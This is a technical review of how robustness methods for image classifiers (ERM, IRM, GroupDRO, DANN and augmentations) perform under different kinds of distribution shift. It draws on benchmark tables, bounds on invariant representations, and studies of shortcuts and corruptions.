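RSC, MMD and SagNet score above ERM under diversity shift and below it under correlation shift. VREx and GroupDRO do the opposite, and no algorithm scores above ERM under both types of shift.

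Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small extra experiment on ImageNetV2, where the estimated shift is almost entirely correlation shift. They tested ERM and three algorithms that can train on a single domain. ERM had the highest accuracy, 32.4%, followed by CORAL with 31.9% and SagNet with 31.0%. RSC, which had been the best of the four under diversity shift, came last with 28.3%.

SagNet, RSC and MMD, the leaders on diversity shift, do not keep their lead on DomainNet, even though its shift is mainly of that kind (Ye and colleagues estimated a diversity shift of 0.43 and a correlation shift of 0.08). *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) lists DomainNet scores of 44.0% for ERM, 40.3% for SagNet, 38.9% for RSC and 23.4% for MMD. ERM may have been better tuned there, but the other three also score below the 41.2% that ERM reached in DomainBed. MMD scored 39.4% in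 DomainBed, so its result seems to depend heavily on the implementation.

DANN's results also give reason for caution in matching an algorithm to a type of shift. Wiles and colleagues found that DANN was generally the best of the domain-generalization algorithms, but here it has negative scores in both groups.

### How one toy dataset can decide the winner

IRM's results show how the scoring works. On Colored MNIST, IRM's accuracy was 60.2% and ERM's was 29.9 ± 0.9%, so IRM gets +1. On CelebA, IRM's 85.4% is below ERM's range of 86.6 to 87.8%, so it gets −1. On NICO, its 73.3% is within ERM's range of 70.5 to 73.7%, so it gets 0. IRM's total is 0, the same as ERM's, because the 30.3-point gain on Colored MNIST counts as much as the 1.8-point loss on CelebA.

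Average accuracy gives a very different impression. The averages below are calculated from the table above because five of the averages in the original paper do not match their rows.

| Algorithm | All three datasets | Without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | 73.0 | 79.35 |
| VREx | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| MMD | 68.5 | 77.45 |
| ERM | 63.1 | 79.65 |
| RSC | 62.9 | 80.1 |
| Domain MixUp | 62.5 | 80.0 |

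IRM leads ERM by almost ten points when all three datasets are included. Without Colored MNIST, IRM falls slightly behind ERM, and RSC moves into first place. RSC's lead is not good evidence that it is better, because it is less than half a point and the error bars on NICO are nearly two points.

Colored MNIST is useful for testing whether an algorithm can ignore a misleading colour at all. But in an average across datasets, a large effect on one artificial dataset can outweigh small effects on every realistic one, and the average won't show it.

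The +1/0/−1 score limits the influence of any single dataset, but it ignores the size of gains and losses. MMD scored +2 under diversity shift with gains of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 points and a loss of 4.3. Its average on those four datasets is 69.7%, below ERM's 70.5%. Only RSC has a higher average than ERM, at 71.1%. On PACS, ERM's published error bar is 0.0, so SagNet and CORAL each got +1 for a lead of 0.1 points.

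GroupDRO's +1 under correlation shift comes entirely from scoring 32.5% on Colored MNIST, a two-label task where random guessing would score 50%. Without Colored MNIST, no algorithm scores above ERM under correlation shift, and five tie with it.

The selection rules also differed between the groups. Ye and colleagues used training-domain validation on three of the four diversity-shift datasets and test-domain validation on Colored MNIST and CelebA. Test-domain validation was reasonable there, because a model with high accuracy on misleading training domains can have low accuracy elsewhere. But the advantage of IRM and VREx on Colored MNIST therefore depends on having labelled images from the test distribution. In DomainBed, IRM had no such advantage under training-domain validation.

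### Four kinds of subgroup shift

Three of the seven datasets are a small basis for judging correlation shift. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays, and trained over 10,000 models. Its benchmark, SubpopBench, covers subpopulation shift, in which the shares of different groups change between training and testing.

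They describe an input x by core features x_core, which determine the label, and attributes a, which should not. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which stays the same under the shift. The second is above 1 when an attribute is more common with label y than overall, as a water background is with waterbirds. The third is the frequency of the label. Yang and colleagues derive four basic shifts from the last two factors. Three match types already described: spurious correlation, attribute imbalance (low-data drift) and attribute generalization (unseen-attribute shift). In the fourth, class imbalance, some labels are much rarer than others in training but not in testing.

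In the main experiment, the algorithms had no attribute labels for training or validation. The measure was accuracy on the worst group, in per cent. DFR and CRT both train a network, then retrain its final layer on balanced data.

| Dataset | Shifts present | ERM | GroupDRO | DFR | CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, low-data drift, class imbalance | 69.1 | 73.1 | 89.0 | 76.3 |
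| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6 | 68.3 | 73.7 | 69.6 |
| CheXpert (X-rays) | Low-data drift, class imbalance | 41.7 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| MultiNLI (text) | Low-data drift | 66.4 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 65.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR (X-rays) | Low-data drift | 68.6 | 67.4 | 67.1 | 68.1 |
| ImageNetBG | Unseen attributes | 76.8 | 76.4 | 74.4 | 78.2 |
| Living17 | Unseen attributes | 27.7 | 31.1 | 26.3 | 31.1 |

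Yang and colleagues found consistent gains under spurious correlation and class imbalance, little improvement under low-data drift, and no progress on unseen attributes. The last conclusion slightly understates the results on Living17, where several algorithms gained three to five points.

Retraining different parts of the network helps explain the pattern. Training the final layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance, but did not help under low-data drift. Training the feature extractor on balanced data raised it by 1.1 points under low-data drift, with no gain under spurious correlation or class imbalance. With unseen attributes, both changes lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. ERM therefore seems to learn good enough features for spurious correlation and class imbalance but to combine them badly.

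These results are better evidence about reweighting than about invariance. IRM, CORAL and MMD are among the 20 algorithms but are missing from the main table, probably because they need attribute labels to define the domains. Without attribute labels, GroupDRO can only compare the losses of whole classes. This makes it a method for rare labels, which may partly explain its success under class imbalance.

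In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues also studied model selection, comparing simple rules for when to stop training with an oracle that used the worst group's test accuracy. Across six datasets, stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 15.0 points relative to the oracle. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst class lowered it by only 1.8 points and required no attribute labels.

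### Re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The negative result on unseen attributes no longer holds for every method. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) replaces a trained network's final layer with 15 small classifiers. Each assigns an input to the class with the nearest prototype, a learned point in feature space. A penalty keeps prototypes for the same class apart so that the classifiers rely on different features, and their average prediction decides the label. Compared with a carefully trained ERM, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% to 63.0% on Living17 and from 86.4% to 88.1% on ImageNetBG, but fell slightly on the text dataset CivilComments, from 69.4% to 68.9%.

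In some cases, training the baseline better helped as much as changing the algorithm. Longer training, with stronger augmentation for images, raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on CheXpert from 41.7% to 75.6%, as large a gain as the best algorithm in SubpopBench had achieved there. The baselines also vary between studies. Plain ERM scored 27.7% on Living17 in SubpopBench and 48.0% in the later paper, a larger difference than any algorithm made in either study.

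Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the test sets of many benchmarks lack the harmful changes in spurious correlations that the algorithms are supposed to withstand. They say this is why, on these benchmarks, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, and ERM often comes first. Measurements by Ye and colleagues support this for DomainBed, where PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita have no measurable correlation shift and DomainNet has very little. But CelebA and NICO do have such a shift, and no algorithm clearly beat ERM on both, so the choice of benchmarks cannot be the whole explanation.

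Averaging within a test set can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of similar images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse, the reverse of the usual pattern. They found such subsets, some containing more than half of the test set. An algorithm could help on one of these subsets and still look no better than ERM overall.

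Some newer algorithms beat ERM on familiar datasets. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ERM averages 83.8% on PACS, Fishr 85.5% and SAGM 86.4%, while IRM and MMD score below ERM. DynMoE beats ERM by about three points on photographs and art and by five on cartoons, but loses by more than five on sketches, so the better method can differ between domains of the same dataset. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports gains over ERM on all of DomainBed's real datasets, but it uses test-domain validation, which is impossible when the test domain is unknown.

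Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated DomainBed's approach in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, training 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight algorithms for combined inputs, such as video with sound. Rankings again changed with the task. MBCD had the highest average accuracy on kitchen videos with sound, 64.9% to ERM's 59.8%, but came last at diagnosing motor faults.

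Three algorithms in Dong and colleagues' comparison (MOOSA, CMRF and JAT) had a higher mean accuracy than ERM in all ten combinations of dataset and input type that had several training domains. MOOSA's lead ranged from 1.0 to 8.3 points. These results are more encouraging than the paper's description of the gains over ERM as marginal. However, MOOSA lost to ERM on some individual test domains, and other algorithms often beat it.

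## Why does the same method help on one shift and hurt on another?

Most robustness methods correct one particular weakness in the training data or the features, and they help only if the shift exposes that weakness. Some also have side effects that hurt on a different shift. Reweighting cannot supply images that the training set lacks, and features that hide a nuisance attribute lose information about the label when the attribute and label are strongly correlated. Both of these limits can be deduced without experiments. Experiments and correlations suggest that augmentation helps when the altered images resemble the shifted ones, though there are exceptions. A network may also rely on several misleading cues at once, and suppressing one can make it depend more on another.

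### Reweighting cannot supply missing images

Suppose a training set contains three shapes in three colours, and each shape usually has its own colour.

| | Red | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 300 | 3 | 3 |
| Ellipses | 3 | 300 | 3 |
| Hearts | 3 | 3 | 300 |

A classifier that uses only colour correctly classifies 900 of the 918 images, or 98%. Under ERM, also learning shape would improve training accuracy by only two points.

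Weighted resampling gives all nine cells the same total probability, 1/9. Each image's weight is its cell's desired share of the data divided by the cell's actual share. This weight is (1/9) / (300/918) = 0.34 in the large cells and (1/9) / (3/918) = 34 in the small ones, so training draws each rare image 100 times as often as each common one. On the resampled data, the colour classifier is right in only three of the nine cells, while a shape classifier is right in all of them.

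This improvement depends on 18 images, which now make up two thirds of the draws. A large network may memorize them without learning to recognize shapes in general.

Resampling can't give weight to an empty cell, but one missing combination may not matter much. Without any red hearts, resampling the other eight cells equally would still reduce the colour classifier's accuracy to three in eight. A missing colour is a bigger problem. If there are no blue shapes and the other six cells have 300 images each, the weights are already equal, so weighted resampling is the same as ERM. GroupDRO and JTT have the same limit because they too can only reweight existing images. They might still improve accuracy on blue shapes indirectly, by making the network rely less on colour in general, but they don't guarantee this.

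*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows what happens when important groups are almost empty. The task was to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with four artificial cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue matched the label in 95% of the training images. With 8,000 images, the expected number in which all four cues are wrong is 0.05. Accuracy on the worst group was 0.0% for ERM, 0.2% for JTT, 34.4% for GroupDRO and 43.6% for last-layer retraining (DFR). Training on edited images, with all four cues set at random, created the combinations that the other methods could not reweight. It raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% that the network could reach from the animals alone.

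### Invariance can remove the label along with the attribute

Domain-generalization algorithms such as DANN and CORAL look for features that do not reveal the domain. Wiles and colleagues treat each value of the nuisance attribute as a domain, so in the example the features φ should be independent of the colour A. This conflicts with the task if the six small cells are empty. Colour then fully determines the shape Y, so Y = g(A) for some function g, and

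$$\varphi \perp A \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi \perp g(A) = Y$$

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Features that contain no information about colour also contain none about shape, and a classifier that uses them is right one time in three. Even a perfect shape detector would violate the condition, because every square in the training set is red.

Adding counterexamples weakens the conflict only slowly. Let q be the share of each colour's images that show its usual shape, with the rest split equally between the other two shapes. Exact independence requires the classifier to predict each shape at the same rate in every colour. Suppose it predicts each shape a third of the time. Among the red images, which are usually squares, it can correctly label at most a third as squares, plus the share 1 − q that show other shapes. Its training accuracy is therefore at most 4/3 − q when q is at least 1/3,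 and other prediction rates do not raise this limit.

| Share of images with the usual shape, q | Highest possible training accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 98% (the nine-cell example) | 35% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 67% | 67% |
| 33% (no correlation) | 100% |

In practice, the algorithms only penalize dependence, so they can exceed these limits by keeping some information about colour. Resampling also helps, and if it makes all nine cells equally likely, q falls to a third and the conflict disappears.

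Under low-data drift and unseen-attribute shift, each colour in the training set has the same mix of shapes, so there is no conflict. The domain-generalization algorithms that Wiles and colleagues tested helped mainly on these two shifts. This fits the argument, though their experiments did not isolate the cause.

The argument applies only if the domain itself is correlated with the class label. In Colored MNIST, the correlated attribute is colour, and both colours and both labels are equally common in every domain. A feature that records only colour therefore carries no information about the domain. As a result, the penalties in DANN and CORAL do not conflict with the task, but they also do not discourage the model from using colour.

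Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a more general limit for two labels and two domains, S and T:

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{\text{labels}} - d_{\text{features}}\big)^2$$

Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates in the two domains. The distances d range from 0 to 1 and measure how much the label proportions and the features differ between domains (the bound requires d_labels ≥ d_features). Making the features more alike raises the lower limit on the total error, unless the label proportions are also alike. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls algorithms that learn invariant features "fundamentally flawed" when the label proportions differ.

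Equal label proportions don't guarantee success, as another example from Zhao and colleagues shows. The inputs are numbers between −1 and 0 in one domain and between 1 and 2 in the other. The correct label is 1 for numbers between −½ and 1½ and 0 otherwise, so a single rule is right in both domains, and the two labels are equally common in each. Adding 1 to the first domain's numbers and subtracting 1 from the second's makes both domains cover exactly the range from 0 to 1, so the resulting feature is perfectly invariant. But label 1 is now in the upper half of that range for the first domain and the lower half for the second, so any prediction based on the feature is wrong in one of them.

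Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer between three collections of digits with different label proportions. Accuracy on the new collection rose within the first ten iterations, then slowly declined while training accuracy kept rising. The decline is consistent with the bound, but DANN could also have caused it by matching digits with the wrong digits, as in the last example.

Weaker requirements avoid some of these problems. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that full invariance is too strict when the domains overlap, and gives examples where ERM does better. One alternative is to require independence only within each label. Among squares, a perfect shape detector always gives the same output, so it reveals nothing about colour and meets this condition. But if all squares are red, a colour detector meets it too, so the condition no longer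 helps.

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved that no single requirement of this kind is right for every shift. What matters is why the attribute is related to the label:

- If they are unrelated, the features should be independent of the attribute, both overall and within each label.
- If the label causes the attribute, or the selection of the data links them, the features should be independent of the attribute within each label.
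- If a common cause links them, the features should be independent of the attribute overall, but not necessarily within each label.

These rules assume that the features that determine the label are equally common in every domain. If they aren't, only requirements that apply within each domain remain valid.

Kaur et al. offer this as an explanation for the mixed results in Wiles et al. and Ye et al. According to the theorem, an algorithm with the wrong requirement will do worse on some possible distribution. The theorem doesn't establish how much worse, or that any particular benchmark contains such a distribution, and it doesn't cover augmentation or pretraining.

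Their experiments show how much the effect can vary. When the correlation between colour and label changed, ERM scored 30.9%, MMD 29.7% and IRM 50.0%, while guessing between the two labels would score about 50%. CACM, which bases its requirement on the known relation between attribute and label, scored 70.4%. It also uses labels for the attributes, so the choice of requirement may not account for the whole lead. The wrong requirement hardly mattered when only the digits' rotation changed, as all five algorithms scored between 61.2% and 62.4%.

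### Augmentation helps when it resembles the shift

According to Wiles and colleagues, an augmentation works best when it approximates how images with other attribute values would look. For example, random colour changes can fill in some of the missing values when the test set contains new object colours, but not when it contains new viewing angles.

To test this, Wiles and colleagues trained networks under unseen-attribute shift with one RandAugment operation at a time, applied to only some of the images. No operation gave a strong improvement on every dataset. Changing the colours improved accuracy on most datasets but reduced it on Camelyon17, which contains tissue images. Inverting the colours helped on dSprites and Shapes3D but hurt accuracy on MPI3D, SmallNORB and iWildCam. The plots show each operation's deviation from the mean, so "hurt" may mean that it did worse than the other operations,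 not necessarily worse than no augmentation.

Object colour is the shifted attribute in Shapes3D and MPI3D, and Wiles and colleagues call colour changes essential on both, which supports their explanation. Inversion is harder to explain, because it helped on one of these datasets and hurt on the other. Colour changes also did not help as expected on Camelyon17, even though hospitals stain tissue differently. An augmentation has to imitate the shift and preserve the evidence for the label. On Camelyon17, colour changes may not produce the colours of real stains, or they may destroy colour differences that help to identify tumours.

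The choice of label matters for the same reason. A network can identify the colour from a few pixels inside any shape, which probably explains why every method did almost perfectly on dSprites when colour was the label. An augmentation that turned red shapes blue would be useful for recognizing shape, but it would produce wrong labels when the label is colour.

#### Noise training and fog

Training on noisy images helps on some corruptions and hurts on others. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explained this pattern by treating an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies are gradual changes, such as shading, and high frequencies are fine details, such as edges and grain. Random noise has a larger share of high frequencies than ordinary photographs do. Blur also mainly changes high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mainly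 affect low ones.

The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, averaged over five strengths of each corruption. The low-pass network received images without their highest frequencies.

| Training | Clean images | Shot noise | Gaussian blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 90.0 | 82.3 |
| With Gaussian noise | 93.7 | 92.3 | 79.1 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
| Low-pass filter | 92.4 | 74.5 | 89.3 | 81.9 | 69.2 |
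| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 78.3 | 88.4 | 94.6 | 95.3 |

Noise training improved accuracy on shot noise by almost 25 points and reduced it on contrast changes by about as much. Yin and colleagues' explanation is that noise makes high frequencies unreliable during training, so the network learns to depend on low frequencies, which fog and contrast changes disturb.

The filter tests this explanation more directly than a correlation does, because it removes high frequencies without adding noise to the training images. It produced a similar pattern, improving accuracy on noise and blur and reducing it on fog and contrast. On ImageNet, a filter that removed the lowest frequencies had the opposite effect. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 64.6% on fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% on contrast changes, but fell from 44.9% to 39.8% on Gaussian noise.

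Frequency does not explain everything. When Yin and colleagues trained a network with noise that had the same average frequencies as fog, its accuracy on the heaviest fog dropped from 74.3% to 46.3%, so the noise evidently lacked the features of fog that mattered. Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images have most of their content in the low frequencies. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that random changes to low frequencies destroy the normal statistics of an image.

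The trade-off can be avoided. AutoAugment, which uses many different operations, improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast operations. The exception was pixelation, where accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.7%. In *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022), adding waves of specific frequencies to AugMix-style training made a network less sensitive to disturbances across all frequency ranges.

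#### Measuring the resemblance

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured resemblance by how transformations change a network's features. For a transformation t, let f(t) be the average change in the last hidden layer. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption c is

$$d = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

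where 𝔸 is a sample of 100,000 altered versions that the method can produce, and 𝔼[f(c)] is the corruption's average effect. The measure uses the closest sample, not the average one, because a few similar training images can be enough. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images was almost zero.

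They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all 512 combinations of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. The correlation was poor for brightness, and distance also failed to predict AutoAugment's error on fog. Although none of the operations is a blur, overlaying slightly shifted copies of an image looks like motion blur, and combinations with such shifts did well on that corruption.

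These correlations do not prove that resemblance causes the improvement, because combinations with more operations produce more varied images, which could reduce both the error and the distance to the nearest sample. A second experiment provides better evidence, because Mintun and colleagues kept the trained networks fixed and changed the corruptions. They built 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like the original fifteen, at strengths about equally hard for the baseline. They chose the selection procedure before seeing the results for different augmentations. The table shows error rates on ImageNet in per cent. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches.

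| Method | Error, original corruptions | Error, dissimilar corruptions | Gain over baseline, original | Gain over baseline, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian lost most of its advantage on the new corruptions. The new set was not harder in general, since five networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation had errors between 3.4 points lower and 1.1 points higher on it than on the original one. Style transfer also did worse, by 3.4 points, although its repainted images do not obviously resemble any of the original corruptions, so resemblance is probably not the only cause of these losses.

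The broader methods kept a useful part of their gains. Mintun and colleagues also found that adding augmentations unlike the test corruption usually did little harm as long as a similar one was included. This may be why varied augmentation helps on many corruptions, while training on one kind of noise can hurt on others.

How closely an augmentation resembles the shift could also explain some of the results on real photographs. None of the augmentations Hendrycks and colleagues tested can make a Canadian storefront look French, and they helped little with French storefronts. But Random Erasure helped only slightly with occluded clothing, even though it imitates occlusion.

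### Suppressing one cue can increase reliance on another

A shortcut is a cue, such as the background of a photograph, that predicts the label in training but may not do so elsewhere. Most tests of reweighting and invariance involve one known shortcut, while real images may contain several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that many methods reduce a network's reliance on one shortcut but increase its reliance on another.

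In the UrbanCars dataset, the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture shows a car on an urban or country background, next to an urban or country object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of those images, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

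The last three columns of the table show the change from in-distribution accuracy, in percentage points, when the background, the object or both do not match the car. CutMix pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels.

| Method | Shortcut labels used in training | In-distribution accuracy | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
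| CutMix | None | 96.6 | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| GroupDRO | Background | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO | Object | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| GroupDRO | Both | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | None | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

When GroupDRO used only background labels, it nearly removed the loss from unusual backgrounds but more than doubled the loss from unusual objects. With only object labels, the reverse happened. Whether either version appears to help or hurt therefore depends on whether it is tested on unusual backgrounds or unusual objects.

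This follows partly from how UrbanCars is built. Background and object are independent given the type of car, so balancing the backgrounds leaves the object matching the car 95% of the time. The object is still a good shortcut, and the background, which was the network's main alternative, no longer predicts the type of car.

JTT had the same problem without any shortcut labels in training. Its effect depends on which shortcut its first, briefly trained network learns. After one epoch (one pass through the data), that network relied mostly on the background, and using its mistakes reduced the background loss to 8.1 points but increased the object loss to 13.3. After two epochs, the network relied about equally on the two shortcuts, and using its mistakes increased the background loss to 23.3 points but reduced the object loss to 5.3.

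#### Why accuracy can fall in one group while the worst case improves

Alavi derived a rule for when this happens in a simple linear model. The car and each shortcut contribute evidence for or against the correct label, and the classifier adds it up. Suppose the car contributes 1 unit and the two shortcuts, the background and the object, contribute 2 units each. When only the object is misleading, the background cancels it out, so the total is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 and the classifier is right. A method that removes the background's influence changes the total to 1 − 2 = −1, which makes the classifier wrong.

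When both shortcuts are misleading, the total improves from −3 to −1. In this model, removing a shortcut can never reduce accuracy on the worst group, though it may on others. The results from UrbanCars are similar. GroupDRO with background labels had an accuracy of 69.1% on images where only the object was unusual, against 86.4% for ERM. On images where both the object and the background were unusual, it had 39.5%, against 28.4%. CutMix lowered accuracy even in the worst case, but it does not specifically remove either shortcut, so the rule does not cover it.

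Alavi tested the rule on photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Replacing backgrounds at random during training raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but reduced accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Adding or removing watermarks at random raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%, but reduced accuracy on images with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Doing both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. Because each edit changed only one shortcut, this is good evidence that removing a shortcut caused the losses.

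The rule was less exact for the cat and dog images with four artificial cues. Of the statistically significant changes in accuracy, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. But the basic rule predicts no change for groups in which every misleading cue had already been dealt with, and those groups lost 8.5 points on average. In some of these images the animal was hard to recognize, and cues that happened to point to the right answer had been helping the model.

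#### Watermarks in ImageNet

The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues noticed that many ImageNet photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark. When they put a similar watermark on all the validation images, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with different augmentations. Style transfer, which targets texture, reduced the drop in accuracy on renditions from 56.2 to 53.2 points, but the watermark's effect on the carton class grew from 30 to 36 points and reliance on backgrounds rose slightly, from 5.2 to 5.7. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so six points on cartons is three images. The direction of these changes fits the results on UrbanCars, but changes this small could easily be due to chance.

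The effects of several shortcuts do not always add up. In *MiMu* (2025), performance with two shortcuts was sometimes between the results for each one alone. *MiMu* suggests that a weak shortcut may make the network rely less on a strong one, but does not establish this.

A method can reduce reliance on several shortcuts at once. GroupDRO did so on UrbanCars when it had labels for both shortcuts. Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, did better without such labels in training. It trains a separate last layer for each type of augmentation, plus one for unaltered images, and another classifier estimates which layer suits each image. But designing the augmentations requires knowing the types of shortcut in advance. When Alavi added four more cues to the cat and dog images and randomized only the original four, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on images where only the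 new cues were misleading.

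## Why does a later study report that gains carry over from one shift to another?

Jeon and colleagues claim that a method that beats the baseline on one type of shift tends to beat it on others, not that one method is best on every type. Heuristic augmentation did so in their controlled experiments. But it also helped in those experiments when the training and test data had the same distribution, and on three real-world datasets it gave no average gain without pretraining. They still disagree with Wiles and colleagues on some points, mainly small training sets and pretraining on tissue and wildlife images.

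### Two or three shifts at once

Jeon and colleagues combined two or all three of the controlled shifts described earlier (spurious correlation, low-data drift and unseen-attribute shift), applying each to a different attribute. In dSprites, for example, each shape can have its own colour in nearly all the training images, while one background colour never occurs in them. The test set contains every combination of attribute values equally often.

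Each of the five controlled datasets has a label and three nuisance attributes. This allows three versions of each single shift, six of each pair of shifts and six of all three together, for a total of 33 cases per dataset and 165 overall. Three datasets with naturally occurring shifts bring the number of training-test pairs to 168. These are iWildCam, Camelyon17 and fMoW, which contains satellite images from different periods and regions.

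| Dataset | Label | Nuisance attributes | Training images, spurious correlation | Training images, low-data drift | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Shape (3) | Object colour, background colour, size (3 each) | 1,091 | 1,080 | 810 |
| Shapes3D | Shape (4) | Object colour, background colour, size (4 each) | 65 | 624 | 1,280 |
| SmallNORB | Category (5) | Horizontal angle, lighting, elevation (5 each) | 127 | 1,600 | 3,125 |
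| CelebA | Gender (2) | Hair colour, smiling, hair style (2 each) | 227 | 224 | 800 |
| DeepFashion | Type of clothing (2) | Pattern, sleeves, fabric (2 each) | 97 | 112 | 80 |

The training sets are very small because some combinations of attributes are rare in the original data. DeepFashion's test set is small too, so one image changes the accuracy by 1.25 points.

On CelebA and DeepFashion, leaving out one value of a two-valued attribute means only one value occurs in training. Wiles and colleagues required at least two known values for an unseen-attribute shift, so these cases don't meet their definition.

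The study covers more than 100,000 models and 26 algorithms, including the five architectures and four heuristic augmentations from the earlier comparison, as well as SagNet, IRM and GroupDRO. The additions include PnD, which tries to detect and remove spurious correlations, and L2D, which learns to change the style of training images. Six of the algorithms are vision-language models that classify images without further training (the next section covers them). On the controlled datasets, Jeon and colleagues built all the augmentations and specialized algorithms on a ResNet18 and tuned every method on validation images from the training distribution.

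### Why spurious correlation dominates the mixtures

Most algorithms had lower accuracy under concurrent shifts than under single ones, and accuracy tended to fall as the number of shifts grew. Spurious correlation was an exception, because it was harder on its own than low-data drift and unseen-attribute shift together, and adding either of them to it barely reduced accuracy. Jeon and colleagues based this comparison mainly on dSprites and CelebA, where they could make the training sets equally large.

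A calculation for dSprites suggests a reason. A classifier that uses only object colour is right on a third of the test images, even if a background colour is also missing from training, because it ignores the background. Another classifier recognizes shapes but guesses when the size is rare or the background colour is unseen. Both are familiar in 4/9 of the test images, so its accuracy is 4/9 + 1/3 × 5/9, or 63%. Relying entirely on a misleading colour therefore lowers accuracy more than failing on both rare sizes and new backgrounds.

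However, a combination of shifts can be much harder than the hardest of them alone. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, the success rate was between 69.6% and 99.2% under each single disturbance, but between 9.2% and 12.9% under three combinations of disturbances. If failures were independent, even three disturbances that each left a success rate of 69.6% would together leave one of about 34%.

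### How strong is the evidence that gains carry over?

Jeon and colleagues conclude that generalization "tends to be consistent" across shifts, even for algorithms designed for only one shift. Their evidence is a colour-coded chart of each method's average change in accuracy under each shift. They do not report a correlation between gains on different shifts, so it is hard to judge how strong the tendency is or how many exceptions there are. They also report that the heuristic augmentations generally improved accuracy on all the shifts. With pretrained weights, this remained true for every heuristic augmentation except ImageNet augmentation.

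The table shows average accuracy in per cent over all shifts and all five controlled datasets.

| Method | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (baseline) | 62.43 | 81.53 |
| ImageNet augmentation | 69.25 | 80.55 |
| AugMix | 68.99 | 83.15 |
| RandAugment | 71.47 | 85.28 |
| AutoAugment | 69.65 | 85.85 |
| PnD | 68.15 | 77.67 |
| L2D | 66.42 | 82.63 |
| GroupDRO | 63.26 | 81.23 |
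| SagNet | 61.09 | 81.56 |
| IRM | 59.83 | 80.27 |

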